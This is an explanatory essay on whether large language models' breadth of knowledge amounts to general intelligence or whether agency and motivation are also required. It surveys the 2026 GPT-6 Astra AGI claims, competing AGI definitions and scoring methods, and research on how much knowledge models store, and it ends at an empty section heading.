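# Breadth of Knowledge, Agency and Motivation as Markers of General Intelligence in Language Models

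## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level cognitive ability across many domains. Some people consider it hypothetical, while others think it already exists. Researchers have never agreed on how many domains it must cover, how close to human level it must come, or whether it must also act on its own. These questions have become pressing with large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue any passage they are given, and that underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable models at a given time, called frontier models, answer questions on a wider range of subjects than any one person can, including tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history, but they mostly do nothing until someone gives them a task. Some people think this range is enough for general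 intelligence, while others think a system that waits for instructions lacks something essential.

### The claims of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026), from the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp, quotes his post and Brockman's answer that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

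Both men were claiming less than the headlines suggested. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI's launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether the company was declaring it, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Huang's company sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration of the year. R&D World reported an earlier interview in which his working definition of AGI was an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and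 he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Critics responded quickly, and most did not mention goals. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he expected to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said in the same article that AGI has no definition stable enough to test a claim against. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle benchmark on which Astra did extremely well, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

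Buck (2026) makes the other kind of objection in *Money for nothing*, a column for the trade site IT-Online whose byline credits Claude Opus 4.8 as co-writer. He compares Astra with a toddler who escapes from a high chair when the vegetables arrive. The toddler chooses the goal, makes a plan and carries it out. Buck writes that "a mind that cannot want, and cannot refuse, isn't general intelligence" but only labour. The column is mostly jokes, and Buck asserts its central premise, that general intelligence requires agency, without defending it.

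Two philosophers have put the factual part of this objection more carefully, though neither was writing about AGI. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?*, Tom Cochrane accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals once they have a task, but says the goals behind those sub-goals still come from the people who program and instruct the agents. He compares this to football, where running past a defender means nothing without the larger aim of scoring. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) grants that AI agents have real purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but holds that people impose these purposes from outside, whereas living things have their own. He sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could move toward having their own too. By contrast, *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), a theoretical article from BI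 Norwegian Business School, describes agentic AI as already able to evaluate and revise its own goals.

This leaves two testable claims. The first is that a system with sufficient breadth and depth is generally intelligent. Breadth is the range of subjects or tasks in which a system performs competently, and depth is how well it performs within one of them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds a version of this claim. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. His reason is that the things people can ask a language model to do are open-ended. How much breadth and depth is "sufficient" depends on the reference class, which is the people we compare the model with: an average adult, one expert, or all experts together.

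The rival claim combines two assertions, that general intelligence also requires agency or motivation and that current systems lack it. A person can accept either alone. They could think that agency is necessary and that Astra has it, or agree with Cochrane that today's systems have no goals of their own and still call them generally intelligent. OpenAI's charter combines breadth with autonomy when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

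### How a model comes to know things, and how it comes to act

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Developers start with a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers, and feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training program compares this with the token that actually follows, and shifts all the parameters slightly so as to make that token more probable next time. The quantity it tries to make small is

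loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it, in view of everything before it. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, the penalty at that position is about 0.7 (with natural logarithms). If it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6.

The network picks up facts by learning to predict text, without anyone entering them directly. A sentence that begins "The boiling point of ethanol at sea level is" has a right continuation, and only a network whose parameters somehow carry the figure will predict it consistently. Making such predictions across a large share of everything people have written requires grammar and, as Musser puts it, considerable world knowledge. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan, explain in their working paper *Agency in Humans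 and AI* (2025) that the layers let a network hold patterns among patterns, which can work rather like categories or regularities. This is why a model can respond to a "what if?" question whose answer appears nowhere in its training text, although they consider this ability still fairly shallow.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than completing tasks. Given a bug report, it might well produce a second one, since bug reports often follow one another on the web. Developers change this with reinforcement learning. They have the model make many attempts at a task whose outcome they can check, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests. They score each attempt and adjust the parameters so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more probable. This raises the expected reward E[R(τ)], where τ is one whole attempt and R is its score. Google DeepMind's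 AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton point out that it came to make entirely novel moves. A language model, by contrast, starts reinforcement learning with what it learned in pretraining. Brockman told R&D World that a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes when it later tries out ideas, so everything after pretraining goes faster. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning for Astra.

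After both stages, the model still only turns an input into an output. It cannot open a file or recall an earlier session on its own. To act, it needs a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and action loop. The harness places the task in the model's input, along with a list of tools, which are functions such as "search the web" or "run this command". The model outputs the name of a tool and the details of the request. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the input, and the model produces its next output. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. A language model agent is a language model in such a loop, able to take actions and receive their results.

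The harness can greatly affect an agent's score. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, places an agent in small game-like worlds without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the aim. Business Standard reported that the same model, Astra, scored 62.7 per cent on the standard test, which discards the model's internal reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that let it keep that reasoning between moves. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and separating their contributions takes some care.

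There is also no agreement on how much such a system must do to count as an "agent". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that OpenAI uses the word for "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines an agent by whether a model directs its own process and use of tools. They observe that people apply the label to systems that merely call tools, systems that pursue a long-term objective alone, and systems that change their behaviour over time.

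### A research assistant

Much of the argument about AGI conflates terms that are easy to distinguish in an ordinary case. Suppose a research assistant in a battery laboratory has read everything about why a certain electrolyte breaks down, and correctly answers whatever her colleagues ask. She has knowledge, but if she never does anything else, she is what AI researchers call an oracle, a system that answers questions accurately but starts nothing by itself.

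Capability is what she can do when she applies herself fully. If she knows from the literature how to build a test cell but her cells leak, she has the knowledge but lacks the capability. If she builds excellent cells only on the rare days when she tries, anyone who judges her by an average week will underrate her capability.

Now the head of the laboratory asks her to find an additive that slows the breakdown. The first results are ambiguous, so she repeats the measurements for three weeks. An equally skilled colleague would have written up the ambiguous results and stopped there. The two differ in goal-directedness, the tendency to use available capabilities and resources to achieve a goal. But persistence alone would not be enough. When one additive seems to work, she suspects that the test chamber was running cold that week, checks the temperature log, and changes the order of the runs.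 She is showing agency, which means representing the situation, choosing actions that serve the goal, and adjusting them to the results.

Autonomy is the degree to which she does all this without outside prompting, direction or correction. She could finish the same project with a meeting every morning or with no contact for three months. She could also be free to choose her methods but have no say over her topic, as is common for junior researchers. On Cochrane's account, today's AI agents are in roughly the same position.

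Motivation is whatever initiates, guides and sustains her goal-oriented behaviour. The word does not imply feeling. She started the additive project because she was told to, and perhaps she continues it for her salary. One evening she notices that cells discharged very slowly behave oddly. Nobody has asked about this, but she stays late to measure it because she wants to find out. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, a drive to act for what the activity itself yields. A month later she chooses her own project, asking to drop the additive and study the odd behaviour instead.

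In September, Business Standard described an assistant of the middle kind, a system that works "largely on its own once given a goal". Buck, Cochrane and Shea are asking about the assistant who picks her own project. Evidence that a model finishes long assignments therefore does not answer their objection, though a model that never proposes a project could still have agency.

### Seven capacities of agency

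Chai and Railton (May 2025, updated July 2026) treat agency as a profile across several capacities, each a matter of degree, rather than drawing one line between agents and everything else. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no profile. A sponge larva, which swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, has a low one, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. They also think that intelligence develops through agency, but a reader can use their list of capacities without accepting that.

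The table lists their seven capacities and places two systems on each. The chatbot is a model that answers from the conversation alone, without tools, like the early versions of ChatGPT that Chai and Railton describe as only reacting to prompts. Many chat products now search the web and run code, so they fall between the two columns. The coding agent is a model in a harness that lets it read and edit files and run commands, such as Claude Code. The placements are based on how the two systems work, and a few are debatable.

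| Capacity | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: detecting and representing the environment, one's own state and the possible behaviours | Represents the conversation and what it learned in training; detects nothing outside them | Reads files, error messages and a log of its own actions, as far as its tools reach |
| Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and using internal resources to achieve them | Works toward a good reply to the current message | Works toward an end that the user states; forms its own sub-goals |
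| Expectation: assigning expected values to available behaviours | Implicit at most: training made better-rated replies more probable | Also implicit, though it can write out options and compare them before acting |
| Decision-making: selecting and initiating behaviour | Selects words; each reply needs a message first | Selects commands and when to stop, once someone has started it |
| Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time | Can write a plan, which someone else must carry out | Carries out the plan and checks progress by running tests |
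| Learning: noticing when outcomes differ from expectations, and revising | Takes corrections within one conversation | Revises after a failed test; keeps the lesson afterwards only if the harness stores it |
| Autonomy: exercising the other six without outside control | Very low: a person supplies every turn | Substantial over methods, low over ends |

The expectation row is the least certain. Neither system necessarily contains anything like a table of options with values attached, and whether a trained preference for some outputs counts as "assigning expected values" depends on how literally one reads the phrase. Learning is also hard to judge, because the parameters of both systems usually stay fixed after training. Chai and Railton mention newer methods that let an agent adapt while it works, which they group under test-time training.

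Chai and Railton's "goal-directedness" also differs a little from the assistant's. They mean a capacity to have goals and devote resources to them, whereas her three weeks of repeated measurements showed a tendency to do so, and a system can have the capacity without showing much of the tendency. There is no row for motivation. Affect appears only among the further capacities that they reserve for more sophisticated agents, and they leave open whether a machine would need emotion or consciousness to solve problems as generally as people do. Picking one's own project would involve both the second capacity and the seventh, because it means acquiring goals without outside control. They write that people currently set most of the goals of AI systems, while the systems are free to choose sub-goals and plans. They add that the idea of agency doesn't require this limit, since humans and other animals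 revise their final goals too.

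## How definitions of general intelligence treat breadth and agency

People have disagreed about whether AGI includes agency since they began using the term. Mark Gubrud introduced it in a 1997 paper to describe machines that could reason with general knowledge and stand in for a human mind in almost any operation. His description includes no goals or self-direction. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001. It became the title of Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's 2007 book, which describes AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". A very good chatbot could in principle meet Gubrud's description but not the book's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes both descriptions.

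### Intelligence as achieving goals

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "computational part" exclude things like strength and money, because a rich person can achieve more than a poor one without being more intelligent.

Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected some seventy definitions of intelligence and, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard recount in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formula is

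Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the next action for any history of observations and rewards. An environment, μ, is a program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. E contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits therefore has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter wanted simple environments to count for more, as simple hypotheses do under Occam's razor. They also needed the weights to shrink as complexity grows, because E has infinitely many members and the sum could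 otherwise be infinite.

Under this definition, an agent scores high only by earning reward in a great many environments, and how much it earns depends on the actions it chooses. But it never chooses what the reward is for, so its goals are always given to it. The environment also moves first in every round, so an agent's score doesn't suffer if it never initiates anything. By this standard, Cochrane's complaint that people supply the goals of AI agents doesn't count against the agents, and the research assistant who only takes assigned projects could be just as intelligent as the one who picks her own.

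Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this choice can change the ranking of agents so much that they called the measure "entirely subjective". The formula helps clarify what a goal-based definition implies, but we can't use it to decide whether GPT-6 Astra is more intelligent than a person.

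OpenAI's charter, with its "highly autonomous systems", is much looser. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work but needed someone to approve every step would meet the charter's condition about work and fail the one about autonomy. The charter doesn't define "highly" or "most", so it is unclear whether many systems would qualify. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have used a cruder economic definition, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions too.

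### Do language models have goals?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, used McCarthy's definition against language models in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his view, a system without a goal merely behaves and isn't intelligent. Language models learn to predict what a person would say next, which Sutton doesn't count as a goal because predicting the next token changes nothing in the world. He also thinks that without a goal they can't learn from experience as animals do. A reinforcement learner tries an action and learns from the reward whether it was good, but on Sutton's account, when a language model answers a question in ordinary use, nothing that happens next determines whether the answer was right.

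Patel replied that predicting the next token is a goal, and that developers can add others. By then, models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to working out the consequences of known rules than to learning how an unfamiliar world behaves. In an essay after the interview, Patel argued that the two kinds of training are not clearly distinct, since one can describe next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with single-token episodes.

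Sutton has the stronger argument in this last exchange. In pretraining, the next token in the text is the same whatever the model outputs, so the model doesn't learn what its own actions cause. But this is only true of pretraining. When a developer trains a model on programming tasks, whether the tests pass depends on what the model did. The claim about learning after training ends still holds, because a model's parameters usually stay fixed from then on. That is a serious limitation, but it is different from having no goals, since people with severe amnesia still have goals.

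### Breadth as the test

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) made the best-known early claim of general intelligence in a language model, using a definition that does not require the model to have its own goals. In it, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported on an early version of GPT-4, which they tested on problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields. They used a definition that a group of psychologists signed in 1994, which lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. They acknowledged that inner motivation and goals are a key aspect of some definitions of AGI, and did not claim that GPT-4 had them. They also considered Legg and Hutter's definition too narrow because it excludes a brilliant oracle with no preferences. They listed agency and intrinsic motivation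 as a direction for later work.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), people mostly agreed on what GPT-4 could do but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a numerical score for general intelligence. They define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities match or exceed those of a well-educated adult in both breadth and strength. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists have developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. They draw ten broad abilities from the theory and assign ten points to each, so an AI that scores 100 counts as an AGI. They then divide these abilities into smaller ones that an evaluator can test with short tasks.

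| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, but these scores still show how the definition works. Knowledge counts for at most ten points out of a hundred. The questions cover what well-educated people have usually come across, such as the net force on an object moving at constant speed, or the aims of the Congress of Vienna. A model that also knows the maritime law of forty countries gets no extra points, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately compare models with one educated person, not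 with all educated people combined. The definition therefore gives very little support to the view that models are generally intelligent because they know more than any individual.

Agency gets even less weight. Planning is worth a single point, which GPT-5 received. The sample task is to arrange a two-week trip through three European cities with only certain direct flights available. No item on the list tests whether a system would start a project, or continue one that nobody was checking. The closest is in long-term memory storage, where a system should remember a user's preferences and apply them "unprompted over time". This involves a little self-started behaviour, but its purpose is to test memory.

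The omission is clearly deliberate. Hendrycks and colleagues define several other kinds of AI alongside AGI, including "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely without people, acquire resources and defend its own existence. They say that strategically important kinds of AI like this could arrive before or after AGI. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) makes the same division by proposing a separate scale for what a system can reliably do once deployed, including using tools, revising itself and recovering from errors without hints. It treats the psychometric abilities as a description of what the system can think.

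*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, so matching it is the wrong test. This seems too strong, because even if humans are specialists of some sort, a person's range is obviously wider than a chess program's, and that difference is most of what people have wanted the word "general" to describe. The objection does apply to the details of the test, though. A list of abilities that psychologists made to describe differences between people could easily miss an ability that every healthy person has, and getting up in the morning and deciding to do something may be one of them.

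### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Google DeepMind has published two influential attempts to define general intelligence. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues rated systems on performance and generality. Performance levels run from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "Superhuman". They placed ChatGPT and its rivals of the time at Emerging AGI, and wrote that Competent AGI was probably closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

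"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability, according to whether people use a system as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent, in order of increasing autonomy. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't require them. A Competent AGI that a hospital uses only as a consultant is still a Competent AGI. In their survey of how researchers evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent also treat autonomy as a separate dimension, one of five that include goal-directed behaviour.

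The second framework, published by Burnell and colleagues in March 2026, invites comparison with the 2007 formula because Morris and Legg are both co-authors. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. An evaluator would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, then calculate what share of the adults the system outperforms on each faculty. This comparison group is easier to outperform than the skilled adults used in *Levels of AGI*.

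This framework gives agency a larger place than the psychometric one does. Its executive functions include setting and maintaining goals, planning, and suppressing a habitual response when it doesn't suit the goal. Memory includes remembering to carry out a plan at the right time, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. But Burnell and colleagues leave out propensities, their term for what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A system that could set itself a sensible goal when a test required one would get full marks, even if it never set a goal otherwise. They consider propensities very important for deciding whether to deploy a system, but say that a full account was beyond the scope of their paper.

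Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, and admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The framework has not yet produced any verdicts. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and they think existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

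### Intelligence as learning efficiently

François Chollet rejects the premise that all these lists share. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task tells you little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. A program that plays superb chess after forty million games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system started with, what experience it had, and how different the test was from that experience. Without the weights and technical apparatus, his formula looks roughly like this:

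intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

For a given level of skill, Chollet's definition rates a system's intelligence higher when generalisation difficulty is greater, meaning that the test goes further beyond what the system has already met, and lower when the system has had more experience. A language model's experience includes a large share of everything people have written, so it could have very broad knowledge but rather low intelligence. This makes Chollet's definition the strongest challenge, among the definitions discussed here, to treating breadth of knowledge as evidence of general intelligence.

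Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't require agency, and neither did his original test, ARC, which consisted of static puzzles. The test-taker works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to another. ARC-AGI-3 uses unexplained games that require some agency, though the definition hasn't changed.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* says a learning-based definition has the advantage of giving evaluators something obvious to measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that without a principled account of what learning requires, a system that had seen nearly everything in pretraining could meet the definition by merely simulating learning. To apply Chollet's formula to a commercial model, an evaluator would need to know what was in its training data, which companies generally don't publish.

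In a rough test of how much these definitions disagree, Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check one strong claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It was supported under the performance-based family, but not under the psychometric family, the skill-acquisition family, or the family that includes *Levels of AGI*. He could not judge it under the economic family because he had no evidence about AI replacing workers. He did the selection and scoring alone and says that others need to repeat it, so the exact tally deserves little weight. But the split is easy to understand from the definitions themselves, which, as he puts it, measure different quantities.

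### Combining the scores

People who agree on a list of abilities must still decide how to score a system with a very uneven profile. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points for each ability, but they warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have something like amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the full profile.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks adding up is the wrong method. It assumes that abilities are compensable, meaning that brilliance at one thing can make up for being hopeless at another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that depends on a number p:

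AGI(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The smaller p is, the more a weak ability lowers the result. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value, which gives a number proportional to the area under the curve. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7 and GPT-5 gets 24.

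This matters a lot for agency. For example, a hypothetical system could score 95 out of 100 on each of ten cognitive abilities but 5 on agency.

| Way of combining scores | GPT-5, from its 2025 profile | Invented system, agency left out | Invented system, agency as eleventh ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58 | 95 | 86.8 |
| Geometric mean | 16 | 95 | 72.7 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 95 | 36.0 |
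| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 24 | 95 | 68.3 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 95 | 5 |

(Fourati uses 58 for GPT-5's total where Hendrycks and colleagues print 57.)

The invented system is close to AGI if its scores are combined with the arithmetic mean, but about as far from AGI as a system could be if only its lowest score counts. If agency had the weight that Hendrycks and colleagues give to planning, one point in a hundred, the arithmetic mean would be 94.1, barely below the 95 that every method gives when agency isn't on the list. The method of combining scores can therefore amplify a judgement that agency is essential, but that judgement has to be made separately.

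Fourati defends the stricter averages by arguing that abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs a way to store what is learned, so a failure in one ability limits the others. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part. Burnell and colleagues are stricter in one respect, holding that a system that lags behind people on any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

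A zero on one ability can't rule out general intelligence in every case. Consider a deaf woman with perfect scores on nine of the ten psychometric abilities and zero on auditory processing. Her arithmetic mean is 90, but her geometric mean and lowest score are both 0, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The geometric mean and lowest score only make sense for abilities that the others rely on. Anyone who treats agency as a requirement for general intelligence therefore has to argue that other abilities rely on it, as they do on working memory but not on hearing.

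GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the 16 in the table depends on which number he chose. With a floor of one point out of a hundred, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39. He supports his scores by noting that his 24 for GPT-5 is close to the 18 per cent that a stronger version of the model got on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, and that his 7 for GPT-4 is close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the tests have unrelated scales and two such matches could easily happen by chance. A different floor would also have changed his score in each pair.

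### General ability or learned achievement?

Psychologists infer general intelligence from correlations between test scores, rather than by adding up items on a list. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. He proposed that a single underlying factor, which he called g, explains the pattern. The standard check is to find the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. In humans, this combination typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). If language models showed the same pattern, one might say that they have general intelligence in the psychologists' sense.

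Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and this pattern is stronger among models than among people. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found an average correlation of 0.73 between two tests, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90 per cent, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science.

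Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether such results indicate artificial general intelligence or achievement, and later writers describe their answer differently. Krakauer reports that they favoured achievement, while according to the construct-validity paper they named the factor "Artificial General Ability". Similarly, two pupils can get the same mark in chemistry, one because she can work out problems she hasn't met before and the other because he has seen the questions. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has learned, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to deal with something new. A model trained on much of the web could resemble the second pupil on every test, and its scores would still all rise together.

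Several things can produce a large general factor without any general ability. The simplest is time, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer removed this trend by measuring how far each model's score on each benchmark was above or below the score expected from its release date. The factor's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so time explains some of the effect but far from all of it. Models also learn from overlapping text, and the companies that build them know which benchmarks people will use and work to improve on them. Neither happens to the same degree with people taking an IQ test. Size also plays a part, since in Ilić and Gignac's data the number of parameters explained about a quarter of the differences between models in the general factor.

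Krakauer found signs of specialisation after subtracting the factor. Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate science, as did scores in school arithmetic with scores in short programs, but scores in one pair correlated negatively with scores in the other. The factor also seemed to weaken as companies began training models to reason at length. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 on. The later group contained only four models, and Krakauer says the numbers are too small to confirm a second factor.

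A large factor can't establish general intelligence in the sense most people care about, because it describes how models differ from one another. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. If every model did, that test would add no variation and the factor would look just as strong. The method can't detect an ability that all models lack or one that nobody has tested, and it could miss agency for either reason. Krakauer's data did include one benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software, but only about a fifth of the models had a score on it, and it wasn't among the five he used to calculate the factor.

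Dhar and colleagues propose to stop searching for a hidden trait and instead measure a model's average performance over a broad and changing range of tasks, without using the word "intelligence". They argue that this loses little, because the models with the best scores on ARC-AGI puzzles are not always the ones people prefer in side-by-side comparisons, or the best at practical jobs such as pulling names and dates from documents. Their proposal is much like Legg and Hutter's formula, with a chosen mix of tasks in place of the infinite set of environments. The choice of tasks determines whether breadth is enough to do well. It would be enough for a mix of exam questions, but not for one that includes running a small business for six months.

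## How much language models know compared with human experts

Language models do very well on exam questions and almost certainly hold more facts than any human being, although the most impressive figures depend on unreliable comparisons. In several sciences, they also give better short written answers than people do, even specialists. They do worse on obscure facts and on admitting ignorance, and written tests measure little of the knowledge people use with their hands.

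### Counting what a model stores

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. Answering a question with two equally likely answers takes one bit, and identifying one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Real facts are hard to measure this way because they are partly predictable. Someone named Giovanni is more likely to come from Milan than from Osaka, but nobody knows exactly how much more likely.

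Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented people. A program gave each person a random name, birth date (from 67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), degree subject (100) and employer (263), and turned these into a short biography. Apart from the name, one person's details come to about 47 bits. The largest collection had 20 million people, or roughly a billion bits including names. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on these biographies, measured how accurately each model had learned the details, and calculated the fewest bits that any system would need to be that accurate. This minimum came to about 2 bits per parameter across models of many sizes and shapes. They found that the models could also use this knowledge to answer questions, not just recite the text.

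That figure applies to ideal conditions, in which each fact comes up about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, the models stored only 1 bit per parameter. Shrinking each parameter to 4 bits after training, which makes a model cheaper to run, cut the original figure to 0.7 bits. Junk text reduced storage the most. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact came up 100 times, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When a special marker preceded the useful passages, much as a web address identifies an encyclopaedia, they stored half as much as they did without the junk.

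Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no structure at all, strings of tokens that a program picked at random. Nothing in a random string helps to predict the rest of it, so a model can only beat chance by storing the string. The amount it has stored is

bits stored = H(x) − [−log₂ p(x)]

where H(x) is the number of bits needed to write down the string x without the model, and −log₂ p(x) is the number needed with the help of the model's predictions. If a string takes 1,000 bits alone and 100 with the model's help, the model has stored 900 bits of it. Morris and colleagues added more and more strings until the total stopped rising. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

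Neither number holds for every model. Morris and colleagues list capacities only for models with up to about seven million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with a trillion means extrapolating more than 100,000-fold. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a different family of models, which stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

### A lifetime of memory

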